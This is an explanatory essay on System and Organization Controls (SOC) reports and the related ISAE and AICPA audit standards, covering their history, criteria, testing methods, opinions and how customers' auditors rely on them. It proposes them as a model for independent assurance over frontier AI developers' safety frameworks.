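# Service Organization Control Reports as a Model for Assurance over AI Safety Controls

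## Why one examination can serve many customers

A service organization control (SOC) report, known since 2017 as a System and Organization Controls report, gives the result of an independent accountant's examination of a company that provides a service to other businesses. The accountant examines the company's controls: the policies, procedures and technical measures that lower the risk of something going wrong in the service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the US rules for this work, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that the reports are meant to help users assess and address the risks of outsourcing. Payroll processors, cloud hosts and medical-claims processors commission these reports and give them to their customers. Companies that build the most capable AI models stand in a similar position toward the businesses that use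 those models, so the SOC report is an obvious candidate for giving outsiders confidence in AI safety controls. How well it would suit that purpose depends partly on why it works for existing services, where it grew out of a problem of duplicated effort.

### The cost of checking a supplier

A company that outsources a task is still responsible for the result. *Replacing SAS 70*, a 2010 Journal of Accountancy article by Judith Sherinsky of the AICPA's staff, gives the example of health insurers that hire an outside firm to process claims. The firm sends each insurer its claims costs for the period, and the insurer puts those figures into its financial statements. The insurer's auditor must examine them as carefully as figures the insurer produced itself.

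Sometimes customers can do the checking alone. For example, an investor who tells a broker exactly what to buy and sell can record each order and compare the record with the broker's statements. If the investor lets the broker trade at its own discretion, the investor has no independent record to compare, because all the information comes from the broker. The investor's auditor may then need to know whether the broker's safeguards against error work.

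In principle, each client's auditor could examine the provider directly. But if a payroll processor had 300 clients (the number is only for illustration), 300 audit teams would question the same staff, ask for much the same files and test the same software. Sherinsky objected to the disruption to the provider. It would also be wasteful, since every client would be paying for the same tests. The usual solution, which the Corporate Counsel Business Journal also illustrates with payroll, is for the processor to hire one auditor, who does the work once and writes a report that every client can use.

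Customers whose concerns have nothing to do with accounting face the same difficulty. Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young, who chaired an AICPA task force on the subject, gave the example of a health care provider that sends patient data to an outside analyst and has little means of monitoring the analyst's privacy controls. Such a customer can ask the supplier directly, and will often get a list of frequently asked questions or controls. Halterman explained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) that this falls short because suppliers had no agreed standard for an adequate description of a system, measured their controls against inconsistent criteria, and, outside financial reporting, had no well-recognized form in which an independent accountant could confirm the answers. Besides the saving, a shared examination gives each customer a common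 standard and an outside check that it would struggle to arrange alone.

A shared examination may not cover everything that each customer needs. Under the international standard for this work, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the provider describes its system to meet the common needs of a broad range of customers, and the description may leave out something that one customer considers important. This matters little for payroll, because clients want nearly the same thing from the processor. It matters more for a service like a general-purpose AI model, which customers put to very different uses.

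### The parties and the vocabulary

Accountants call the payroll processor the service organization and each of its clients a user entity. The service auditor examines the processor at the processor's request, and a user auditor audits a client's financial statements. International ethics rules require the service auditor to be independent of the processor but not of every client, which would be nearly impossible when the processor has hundreds of them.

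A payroll processor withholds tax from its clients' employees' wages and sends it to the government. If the money arrives late, the client may owe interest and penalties, which belong in the client's accounts. The processor therefore adopts a control objective, which is the aim that a group of controls is meant to achieve. Here, the objective is that withheld tax reaches the government by the due date. One control might be that a supervisor who did not prepare the payments compares the payments due with the bank's confirmations each day.

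The auditor judges that control against benchmarks called criteria. To assess its design, the auditor asks whether the processor identified the risks that threaten the objective, and whether the control, operated as described, would give reasonable assurance that those risks would not prevent the processor from meeting the objective. To assess its operation, the auditor asks whether the staff applied the control consistently and whether the supervisor had the competence and authority to apply it. A Type 1 report covers design at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period.

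The processor's management then makes an assertion, a written statement that its description is fair and that its controls meet the criteria. The service auditor gathers evidence and issues an attestation, a written conclusion on whether the subject meets the criteria. In the US, a SOC report results from a type of attestation engagement called an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty.

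The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets the international rules, had its draft standard sent to 37 service organizations. Five replied, and three of them opposed the requirement to provide an assertion. According to the IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2009), the opponents saw little value in a provider's statement when the auditor would apply the same criteria anyway, and they suspected an attempt to shift liability onto them without cutting audit fees. The board kept the requirement because it held that a provider should explicitly acknowledge responsibility for its own system. I find the board's reasoning persuasive, and it matters for any attempt to copy the model, because the company makes the claim about its controls and the auditor's opinion supports or qualifies that claim.

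### From SAS 70 to the SOC reports

The US practice dates from April 1992, when the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, known as SAS 70. It set rules for both the provider's auditor and the customers' auditors, and it covered only controls that bear on customers' financial statements. Businesses soon wanted it for other purposes. Tommie Singleton, an accounting academic, described in ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) how data centers and cloud companies found that prospective customers worried most about security, and how a SAS 70 report became a way to win them over. CIO Insight's *Service Organization Control Reports Demystified* (2011) noted that contracts also came to require one. Under the rules, only the provider, its customers and their auditors could use the report, yet many large companies posted theirs online as a seal of approval.

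No SAS 70 certification ever existed, although some vendors claimed to have one. Under SAS 70, the provider's management chose which controls the auditor would evaluate, so the examination could omit a critical one. The research firm Gartner complained about these problems in a July 2010 press release, which survives as InsuranceNewsNet's *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Its analyst Jay Heiser said that a vendor's claim to be "SAS 70 certified" showed "either ignorance or deception". Gartner's analysts said that the fuller version of the examination, which included testing over a period, gave a very high degree of assurance about the controls the auditor had examined, but they warned customers never to assume that those were all the controls that mattered.

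Meanwhile, the lack of an international standard was bringing back the duplication that shared reports had removed. Accountants in many countries used SAS 70, but Canada, the UK, Australia and Japan had their own standards or guidance. According to Marcum's *The SAS 70 Audit Standard is Changing! Are you prepared?*, many providers with customers in several countries had to complete more than one audit. The IAASB approved an international standard, ISAE 3402, in September 2009 and published it that December. The AICPA replaced the provider's side of SAS 70 with Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16), which it based on ISAE 3402. Both standards took effect for reports on periods ending on or after June 15, 2011. SSAE 16 required a written assertion from management and barred auditors from reducing their tests because of earlier years' results.

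SSAE 16 was limited to financial reporting, as SAS 70 was supposed to be, so in 2011 the AICPA introduced a family of reports that covered security and privacy separately from financial reporting. SSAE 18, issued in April 2016 and mostly in force from May 2017, replaced SSAE 16 and nearly all the other attestation standards with one reorganized set, but the division between the reports remained.

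### Which report covers what

The three main reports differ in what they cover, the criteria they use and who may read them. The table draws on *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix on the US Labor Department's website, and on *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016).

| Report | Subject | Yardstick | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | Control objectives stated in the provider's description | The provider, its customers and their auditors |
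| SOC 2 | Controls relevant to one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | The provider and others who know the system well enough, such as customers, business partners and regulators |
| SOC 3 | The same as SOC 2, with a shorter description and no account of the tests | The Trust Services Criteria | Anyone |

Two features of SOC 2 matter for AI. First, its criteria are published and common to all providers, whereas each SOC 1 provider states its own objectives. A SOC 2 provider still decides which services and which of the five categories the examination covers. Second, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the provider met its service commitments, which are its promises about the service. SOC 3 is for readers who want a public statement, though Halterman conceded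 that in many cases it would not give them enough detail.

ISAE 3402 is the counterpart of SOC 1 outside the US. A Type 2 report under either standard gives the same level of assurance, according to Moore Kingston Smith's *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained*. Accountants do SOC 2-type work abroad under ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, rather than under ISAE 3402.

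The IAASB drew that line on purpose. Its draft had let auditors adapt ISAE 3402 to controls over matters such as production quality, but several respondents objected that it gave no guidance on how to do so. The board considered adding guidance but concluded that, given the variety of services involved, anything short enough to fit would be too generic to help. It also considered including controls "closely related" to financial ones, but worried that auditors would then apply the standard to engagements it did not suit. An examination of AI safety controls would therefore normally fall under the general rules for examinations, ISAE 3000 or its US equivalent. Those rules cover almost any subject, but someone else must supply the criteria.

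### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework might commit a company to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay the release of any model that crosses a set threshold until stronger protections are in place. Frameworks typically address catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Deployers, organizations that use these models in their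 own products or work, are in roughly the same position as the payroll client because they depend on controls that another company operates.

A deployer can learn from the published framework what the developer intends to do. Most evidence of what the developer actually does is in the material that Homewood and colleagues list for a reviewer, such as internal reports, system documentation, staff interviews, monitoring systems and codebases. A deployer cannot tell from public documents whether the weapons test took place before the release decision, or whether an engineer switched off a monitoring system for a month. Regulators, competitors and the public cannot tell either, and the company's own board and employees with limited visibility may not know. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party check compliance. They separate this from judging adequacy, meaning whether the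 framework and the company's implementation of it would contain the risks, so a developer could comply fully with an inadequate framework.

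## What the auditor examines and what the report says

A service auditor checks the company's description of its system, the design of its controls and, for a Type 2 report, how those controls operated. Homewood and colleagues distinguished checking compliance from judging adequacy, and an examination involves some of both. The auditor judges whether the controls are adequate for an aim, but someone else has usually set that aim. The report's value to a reader therefore depends a good deal on who set the aim and how precisely they worded it.

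### The governing standards

According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), an accountant applies two or more sections of the US attestation standards at once, depending on the type of engagement and the subject. AT-C 105 contains the concepts common to all attestation work. The 200 series covers types of engagement, with AT-C 205 for examinations and AT-C 210 for reviews, which give only limited assurance. The 300 series adds rules for particular subjects, including AT-C 320 for controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. A SOC 1 examination therefore falls under AT-C 105, 205 and 320. SOC 2 has no section of its own, so auditors apply AT-C 105 and 205 along with criteria and guidance that the AICPA publishes separately.

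Outside the US, ISAE 3000 serves the same purpose as AT-C 105 and 205, and ISAE 3402 the same purpose as AT-C 320. The two systems are similar because the AICPA based its sections on ISAE 3000, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016) reported. They differ on who may issue a report. Only certified public accountants can prepare a SOC 2 report, according to the slides for the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), whose speakers included the chair of the AICPA's SOC 2 task force. ISAE 3000 also allows competent practitioners who are not accountants, if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the profession's. An organization that specializes in testing AI models could therefore in principle report under ISAE 3000, but could not issue a SOC 2 report.

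US accountants can also perform a direct examination under AT-C 206, in which they measure the subject against the criteria without obtaining a written assertion from the company, as the training provider CPA Academy explains. This might suit a company that will open its records but will not sign a statement about them. Accountants cannot use it for SOC 1, because AT-C 206 does not apply to subjects that have their own section in the 300 series.

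### Suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), an auditor may accept an engagement only if it has a rational purpose, an appropriate subject and suitable criteria that the intended readers can see, and if the auditor can reasonably expect to obtain evidence. An auditor therefore could not use ISAE 3000 to tell customers that a company complies with an internal policy that the customers cannot read.

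ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of suitable criteria:

- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps readers make decisions.
- Completeness: the criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply the criteria to the same facts get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the criteria do not tilt the result in anyone's favor.
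- Understandability: readers can follow what the conclusion means.

AT-C 105 lists four characteristics of suitable criteria. The accounting firm Linford & Co's *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* gives them as relevance, objectivity, measurability (in numbers or in words) and completeness. Objectivity corresponds roughly to neutrality, and measurability covers much of what reliability covers. The US list has no separate entry for understandability.

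Suppose a software host wants an auditor to confirm that it "protects customer files appropriately". Two auditors could look at the same facts and disagree, so the criterion is neither measurable nor reliable. "The host removes a former employee's access within one working day" is much better on both counts, because anyone with the personnel records and system logs would reach the same answer. But it is far from complete, because it leaves out current employees who have more access than they need. It is fairly easy to write a single precise criterion, but hard to write a set that covers everything a reader of the report would care about.

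If the auditor discovers after accepting the work that some criteria are unsuitable, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues cannot give a clean conclusion.

### Who sets the aim in SOC 1 and SOC 2

A SOC 1 provider could set itself an easy test, because its own control objectives become part of the criteria. As a partial safeguard, the text of ISAE 3402 from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants requires the auditor to evaluate whether the objectives are reasonable, for example whether they form a complete set and relate to the kinds of statements that customers make in their accounts. A regulator, a user group or a professional body can also set the objectives, and the report must then name that party.

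SOC 2 uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria instead. These descend from two older sets, WebTrust for electronic commerce (1997) and SysTrust for system reliability (1999), which merged in 2003. They build on a widely used framework for internal control from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a group of US accounting and finance associations. The criteria fall into five categories:

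- Security: the provider protects its systems and information against unauthorized access and damage.
- Availability: the system is up and usable as the provider has committed.
- Processing integrity: the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorization.
- Confidentiality: the provider protects information that it has agreed to keep confidential.
- Privacy: the provider handles personal information properly from collection to disposal.

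The Center for Audit Quality (2022), a US body that represents audit firms, describes security, availability and processing integrity as qualities of the systems, and confidentiality and privacy as qualities of the information in them. The Waterloo slides treat security as the base category, to which a provider adds others. A set of common criteria applies to all five categories.

The provider addresses its risks through controls that, if they work, give reasonable assurance that it will meet its objectives. It chooses these controls itself, since the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) does not list mandatory ones. For example, common criterion 2.1 is that the provider obtains or generates relevant, good-quality information and uses it to support its internal control. Below each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics to consider when deciding whether the provider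 meets it. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, the points under criterion 2.1 include documented data flow diagrams, records of assets and tracking of device locations.

The AICPA's guidance doesn't require a provider's controls to address every one of these points, though readers often take them for requirements. The provider and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. A ten-person company might satisfy criterion 2.1 without a data flow diagram if its system is simple enough for staff to keep track of another way. This flexibility suits companies of very different sizes and lets the AICPA add points about newer threats, such as ransomware, without rewriting the criteria. But two providers can both get a clean SOC 2 opinion with controls of quite different strength, and a customer can find out only by reading which controls the auditor tested.

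The provider also decides what it promises customers, and the SOC 2 opinion depends on whether its controls are enough to keep those promises. A host that promises 99.99% uptime probably needs stronger availability controls than one that promises 95%, even though the same criteria apply to both.

### Scope, description and assertion

The provider and the auditor first agree on which services, categories or objectives, and dates the examination will cover. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor must decline an engagement whose scope is so limited that the report is unlikely to be useful to customers. The provider needs a reasonable justification to narrow the scope later, and expecting a bad opinion on an objective does not justify dropping it.

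Management then writes the description of its system. Under ISAE 3402, a description for SOC 1 work should cover the types of service, the procedures and records used to provide them, how the system handles significant events, the control objectives and the controls. A Type 2 description also includes relevant changes during the period. The description need not be so detailed that a reader could use it to defeat the controls. The AICPA has separate description criteria for SOC 2.

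The auditor reads the description and checks it against the real system. Asking staff is not enough, so the auditor also watches people work, inspects records and may trace individual items through the system. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide, in an extract from the compliance database Unified Compliance, lets the auditor ask management to delete a control from the description if the company has not put it in place. This makes the description accurate, but readers of the final report may never learn that the company had claimed the control. If the false claim stays, the auditor may have to object to it in the opinion. In one model report in ISAE 3402, a provider's description says it uses operator passwords, but the auditor finds them in only two of four applications.

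Management must also support its assertion with its own evidence, which can come from routine supervision, internal audits or customer complaints, but not from the auditor's forthcoming report. If management refuses to provide the assertion after the auditor has accepted the job, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows it. Near the end of the audit, management signs a separate letter to the auditor disclosing any fraud, design weaknesses or control failures it knows of. If management will not reaffirm the assertion in that letter, or confirm there that it has provided all the relevant information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion.

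These rules put some pressure on management to be honest, but management can disclose only the failures it knows about. Its letter does not help much if nobody at the company was looking for failures.

### Risk and design

The provider has to identify what could prevent it from meeting each objective, such as a former employee using an old password to copy a customer's files. The auditor checks that work, links each risk to the controls meant to address it, and determines which controls are necessary. The auditor also assesses the risk that the provider's own account is materially wrong and plans the work accordingly, so a new monitoring system that only two people understand would probably get more attention than a door lock.

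A badly designed control is inadequate even if staff follow it perfectly. In another of ISAE 3402's model reports, a company regularly changes its application programs, but its procedures do not require independent approval or testing before a change goes live, so the auditor qualifies the opinion on design. A weak control does not always lead to a qualified opinion, because other controls aimed at the same objective may make up for it.

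A Type 1 examination stops at this point. Since the auditor has not tested whether the controls operated, the report gives no assurance that the company achieved its objectives, even on the date it covers. It can still be useful for a new service with no history to test.

### Tests of operation

A Type 2 examination under ISAE 3402 ordinarily covers at least six months. A shorter period can be appropriate if the system is new, if the company hired the auditor late or if it changed its controls significantly, and the auditor may explain the reason in the report. To test a control, the auditor has four main methods, which the software host's removal of former employees' access can illustrate:

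- Inquiry: the auditor asks the system administrator how the team learns that someone has left and what it does next.
- Observation: the auditor watches an administrator close an account.
- Inspection: the auditor compares personnel records with system logs to see when each account closed.
- Reperformance: if the host also checks its active accounts against the staff list every quarter, the auditor repeats the check and compares the results.

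Inquiry alone is not sufficient. Observation is stronger, but it covers only the time of the visit, and people tend to be careful when an auditor is watching. Inspection and reperformance can cover the whole period if the control leaves records. If it leaves none, the auditor may need to test it at various times during the period.

The auditor also has to consider whether the control depends on other controls. If the personnel department leaves contractors off its list of departures, the host could close every account on the list within a day and still leave former contractors with access. So the auditor would need evidence that the list is complete.

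Automated controls can need less testing because ISAE 3402 treats computer processing as inherently consistent. Evidence that the company installed an automated control and manages program changes properly may be enough to show that the control worked throughout the period.

The number of items an auditor tests for a manual control depends partly on how often the control runs. An auditor might examine every instance of a quarterly control, pick particular months for a monthly one, and draw a sample for a control that runs hundreds of times a day. Only sampling supports a conclusion about instances the auditor did not examine. If the auditor selects an item but cannot test it, perhaps because the record is missing, it counts as a failure. Otherwise, a company could improve its results by losing records.

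The auditor can use tests by the company's own internal auditors after checking their quality, but a Type 2 report must disclose this where it describes the tests. The auditor can also bring in outside experts, and an accounting firm would almost certainly have to do so to examine controls on dangerous AI capabilities. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate an outside expert's competence and objectivity, including any interests or relationships that might compromise the expert. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard to reflect an ethics project on external experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The partner in charge must still know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion.

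### Why a clean opinion can come with exceptions

An exception is a case where a tested control did not work as described. Suppose the auditor samples 40 departures and finds that one account stayed open for nine days. The auditor must investigate the nature and cause of the failure. If the failure rate is within what the auditor expected and considers acceptable, the control may still count as effective. Otherwise, the auditor can test further or check whether another control achieved the same objective. For example, the host's system might block any account unused for two days, and the auditor might confirm from the logs that it blocked this one. If no other control achieved the objective, the auditor may conclude that the host did not meet it.

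The auditor can dismiss a failure in a sample as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and must first do more work to become highly certain that the failure is not representative of the population being sampled.

A clean opinion means that the controls were effective "in all material respects", so it leaves room for small failures. Under ISAE 3402, however, the test results must list every exception the auditor found, with the number and nature of the failures and the sample size, even if the auditor concludes that the company achieved the objective. This is because the auditor does not know each customer's circumstances. Most customers could ignore the open account, but a customer whose files the former employee could access might want to investigate. The standard also encourages auditors to report failures of a control that the company has since removed from its description.

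The opinion itself takes one of four forms. The names can mislead newcomers, since in ordinary English "qualified" is usually a compliment.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|
| Unqualified, or clean | The description, design and (in Type 2) operation meet the criteria in all material respects |
| Qualified | The same, except for a specific problem that the auditor explains |
| Adverse | The problems are so serious and widespread that the subject does not meet the criteria |
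| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no opinion |

A qualified opinion can result from a failed control or from missing evidence. In one ISAE 3402 model report, a programming error stopped a company's automated check of loan payments from working for part of the period. The auditor's tests confirmed that the company's fix worked, but the opinion is still qualified because customers relied on the check while it was broken. In another model report, a computer error deleted the records of the same kind of check, so the auditor could not tell whether the check had worked. When auditors disclaim an opinion because evidence is missing, they ordinarily do not list the procedures they performed, since a long list might give readers more confidence than the disclaimer justifies.

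### The parts of a Type 2 report

A SOC 2 Type 2 report usually has four parts, and sometimes a fifth:

1. The auditor's report, which gives the scope, the responsibilities of each side, the limitations and the opinion.
2. Management's assertion.
3. Management's description of the system, which is often the longest part.
4. The auditor's tests of each control and their results, including any exceptions.
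5. Other information from management, such as plans to correct the exceptions.

Many customers read only the opinion in the first part, but the fourth part shows whether and how the auditor tested the controls they care about. The opinion does not cover the fifth part, although the auditor must read it for material inconsistencies with the description and may ask management to remove promotional claims it cannot substantiate.

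The report covers a past period, and under ISAE 3402 it must include a warning about projecting its findings into the future, because controls may become inadequate or fail. The auditor asks management about significant events between the end of the period and the date of the report, but has no duty to test the controls further. A report on the year to September 30 therefore gives no assurance that the company kept the same controls running in November.

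The restriction on who may use SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports suits some providers because a report can contain sensitive detail, but the reason ISAE 3402 gives is that its criteria are relevant only for informing people who understand how customers have used the system for financial reporting. Other readers might not realize, for example, that an objective depends on something the customer has to do. The auditor may also restrict distribution of the report, but this does not always keep it private. The Waterloo slides link to SOC 2 Type 2 reports for two software companies, Product Fruits and CodeSee.

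SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, according to the Waterloo slides. Companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified" anyway, repeating the mistake that vendors made with SAS 70. A certification body grants a certificate if it decides that an organization conforms to a standard. A SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on a particular system for a particular date or period, and the opinion may be adverse. A company with an adverse opinion still has a SOC 2 report, so customers learn very little from knowing only that a report exists.

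### The 2026 proposals

The AICPA is revising the standards behind all of these reports. On February 5, it announced that its Auditing Standards Board had voted to seek comment on the changes (AICPA, 2026). The main draft, issued on February 26, would rewrite AT-C 105, 205 and 210 and add two sections on sustainability information. A second draft, issued on March 25, would make conforming changes to other sections, including AT-C 320. Proposed changes to the Trust Services Criteria are separate from these drafts.

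The Journal of Accountancy reported that companies want assurance on a growing range of subjects, and that accountants often borrow from financial audit rules when the attestation standards do not cover a problem. Different firms may handle the same problem differently as a result. The comment period on the draft changes ended on June 30, 2026. The AICPA expected to adopt the changes in 2027, and they would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. Until then, the current sections apply. The drafts do not include a section on AI, but the board's sections on sustainability show that it will write one for a new subject when demand is high enough.

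The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the standards for auditing government bodies, supported the overall approach and agreed that the new AT-C 205 would align examinations with financial audits on how accountants obtain reasonable assurance (GAO, 2026). It asked the board to plan how to update the attestation standards whenever the audit standards change, so that practice would not diverge again. It had no specific concerns about the changes to AT-C 320.

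The GAO's objections to the draft for examinations were mostly about wording, but some could affect what auditors do. The current standards tell an auditor to withdraw in certain situations "when possible under applicable law or regulation", and the draft often changes this to "when practicable". The GAO preferred the old phrase because it thought the new one could confuse government auditors about when they may withdraw. It also objected to a sentence saying that the auditor "maintains professional skepticism" while evaluating evidence. The GAO argued that practitioners may not know how strict this duty is because the sentence doesn't use "must" or "should".

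## How customers and their auditors rely on the report

A service auditor tests the provider, but the person relying on the report usually wants to know about one customer. For example, when a retailer outsources its payroll, the retailer's auditor (the user auditor) has to decide whether the wage costs in the retailer's accounts are right. The service auditor has never seen those accounts, so the user auditor must work out how much the tests at the payroll processor prove about the retailer.

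Three closely related standards govern this work. The IAASB approved the revised international standard, ISA 402, in December 2008. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, publishes it with some additions as *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), which it last updated in September 2025. The AICPA's equivalent is AU-C 402, and the GAO noted in 2009 that the AICPA was aligning its draft with ISA 402. Auditors of companies with publicly traded US shares instead follow *AS 2601*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those audits. AS 2601 dates from the SAS 70 era and uses the older names for Type 1 and Type 2 reports, but its requirements for the auditor are much the same.

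A user auditor can check a figure like wages directly, for example by recalculating people's pay, or can test the controls meant to keep it right. The stronger the evidence that those controls work, the fewer direct checks the auditor needs, so a good report saves work. Under AS 2601, the auditor cannot rely on the provider's controls to reduce direct checks without evidence that those controls worked. A Type 2 report can supply that evidence, while a Type 1 report only helps with planning.

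### What the customer has handed over

The user auditor starts with the customer and, under ISA 402, has to understand what the provider does, how large the transactions are, what the contract covers and how closely the two companies' work fits together, which the standard calls the degree of interaction. Interaction is high if the retailer approves each pay run and the processor only calculates and pays, and low if the provider starts the transactions itself, like the broker who trades at its own discretion.

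Where interaction is high, the auditor may not need the SOC report for every purpose. In the Financial Reporting Council's payroll example, the customer can compare the data it sent with the reports it gets back, recompute a sample of payments and check whether the total looks reasonable. If those checks work, the user auditor can test them and reach a conclusion about payroll regardless of the processor's controls. The PCAOB adds that an auditor may decide not to rely on controls at all if gathering evidence about them would be inefficient. A shop with 12 employees is probably such a case, since its auditor could recalculate the year's wages quickly. For large volumes of highly automated transactions, however, direct checks alone may not give enough evidence.

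A company that lacks the expertise or computer systems to run payroll well may reduce the risk in its accounts by hiring a firm that has them. But the chapter *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, in Wiley's 2023 guide to US auditing standards, stresses that the procedures in AU-C 402 are not optional when the provider's work is significant to the customer, despite a common belief that a customer can rely totally on its provider and needs few controls of its own.

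If the customer cannot tell the auditor enough about the service, ISA 402 allows the auditor to obtain a Type 1 or Type 2 report, question the provider through the customer, visit the provider, or have another auditor do work there. The report is usually the cheapest option, but the customer may have no right to one unless its contract provides for it.

### Deciding whether the report is good enough

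The user auditor must be satisfied that the service auditor is competent and independent of the provider, and that the report was issued under adequate standards. ISA 402 suggests asking the service auditor's professional body or other practitioners, and finding out whether a regulator oversees the firm. The PCAOB also suggests, if necessary, visiting the service auditor to discuss the work or reading its working papers. The user auditor often has no direct relationship with the service auditor, so requests go through the customer to the provider, which can refuse to let its auditor talk.

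An auditor's independence can be hard to judge from outside. Many companies now prepare for SOC 2 with software that automatically collects evidence from their systems, and some audit firms have business relationships with the software's vendors. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide for readers of SOC 2 reports, warns that these relationships can threaten an auditor's independence and that the report would lose its credibility if that independence were violated.

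The next task is to match the tested controls to the customer's risks. If the retailer's auditor worries that someone could add a fictitious employee to the payroll and collect the wages, the auditor needs tests of the controls over who can create employee records. Tests showing that the processor paid withheld tax on time do not address that risk. A report meant for many readers may not include the tests of access to employee records, and under AS 2601 the provider's management decides whether the tests cover all of its control objectives or only some.

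The *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2025), by the accounting and consulting group CBIZ, is one of the few sources of figures on how much these reports cover. It analyzes 120 SOC 1 and 73 SOC 2 reports. CBIZ sells these examinations and does not explain how it chose the reports, so its figures are a rough guide to the market. The SOC 1 reports each had from 3 to 65 control objectives. CBIZ advises readers to question a report with four or fewer, because security, program changes and computer operations would account for three, leaving at most one for financial processes.

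The tests can also provide little evidence. KPMG criticizes the "test of one", in which the auditor looks at a single instance and draws a conclusion about the whole period from it. For example, one alert from a security monitoring system shows that the system produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with them all year.

Some controls may not have operated during the period. For example, if a provider had no security incidents, the auditor cannot test how well it responds to them. According to CBIZ, auditors once had to note this in their report when it affected most of the controls under a criterion, but after a change to the AICPA's guidance they no longer have to modify the opinion. A reader could take a clean opinion as evidence that the incident response worked when the auditor had assessed only its design. CBIZ suggests asking the provider about such controls.

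The user auditor also compares the dates of the tests with the customer's financial year. Under ISA 402, a test is weaker evidence the shorter the period it covered and the longer ago it took place. If the tests fall entirely outside the financial year, the auditor cannot rely on them without doing other work. If they cover part of the year, the auditor decides how much more evidence to get about the rest, based on the seriousness of the risk, the length of the gap, any changes in the provider's systems or staff, and how well the customer monitors the provider. In CBIZ's sample, about three-quarters of the reports covered 12 months, and reports came out an average of 70 days after their period ended, with the slowest taking 215 days.

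Finally, the customer's auditor reads the exceptions. Neither exceptions nor a qualified opinion necessarily make the report useless, because the problem may not affect this customer. The report gives the size of any sample that contained exceptions, but under the PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation"), the service auditor need not give the size of the population. Two failures in a sample of 25 could therefore come from a population of 30 or 3,000, and the reader may have to ask for the number.

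CBIZ found at least one exception in 55% of reports, but only 11% had a qualified opinion. Two or three reports had many exceptions clustered around related objectives or criteria and still received a clean opinion. The service auditor has to justify a qualification but does not have to explain a decision not to qualify, so CBIZ advises readers to ask about that decision. Deloitte's 2025 checklist for readers of SOC reports also suggests asking whether the provider checked what harm the failure could have done and whether the service auditor tested the fix.

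These standards apply to auditors of financial statements, not to a security manager who reads a SOC 2 report before signing a contract, although the same questions apply. CBIZ reports that SOC 2 reviews often involve only IT staff, who focus on the overall opinion and any exceptions. Such a review leaves out much of what a user auditor would check.

### Who remains responsible

The user auditor is solely responsible for the opinion on the customer's accounts. The PCAOB explains that the service auditor has not examined any part of those accounts, so the two auditors cannot divide responsibility for them. The user auditor must not cite the service auditor's report as part of the basis for a clean opinion. An investor reading the retailer's annual report will therefore usually not learn from the audit opinion that the auditor used a SOC report.

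ISA 402 has two exceptions. The law may require the user auditor to mention the service auditor's report, as it sometimes does for public bodies. The user auditor may also mention the report if that helps explain why the opinion on the customer is not clean. In either case, the user auditor must state that the mention does not reduce its own responsibility, and may need the service auditor's consent. AU-C 402 has the same rule for opinions that are not clean, according to a paragraph quoted in *can a user auditor make reference to work of a service auditor?*, a discussion among candidates for the US accounting exams.

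If the user auditor cannot get enough evidence about the provider, it must qualify its opinion on the customer's accounts or decline to give one, even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

The user auditor must also ask the customer's management whether the provider has reported any fraud, illegal acts or uncorrected errors. The user auditor asks the customer because the service auditor has no routine way to warn customers directly. Under AS 2601, a service auditor who discovers fraud by the provider's staff first asks whether the provider's management has told the affected customers. If management refuses to tell them, the service auditor informs the provider's audit committee. If the committee does not respond appropriately, the service auditor considers resigning, but customers may not be told at any of these stages.

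### Controls that only the customer can operate

A provider cannot control some risks itself. A payroll processor can calculate wages correctly and still pay a fictitious employee if the retailer put that person on the list. Processors therefore design their services on the assumption that customers will approve pay data before sending it. Accountants call controls like this approval complementary user-entity controls (CUECs). AU-C 402, as given on Safari Books Online's *AU-C 402 Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, defines them as controls that the provider's management assumes customers will implement. If the provider's control objectives depend on such controls, the description of its system must identify them.

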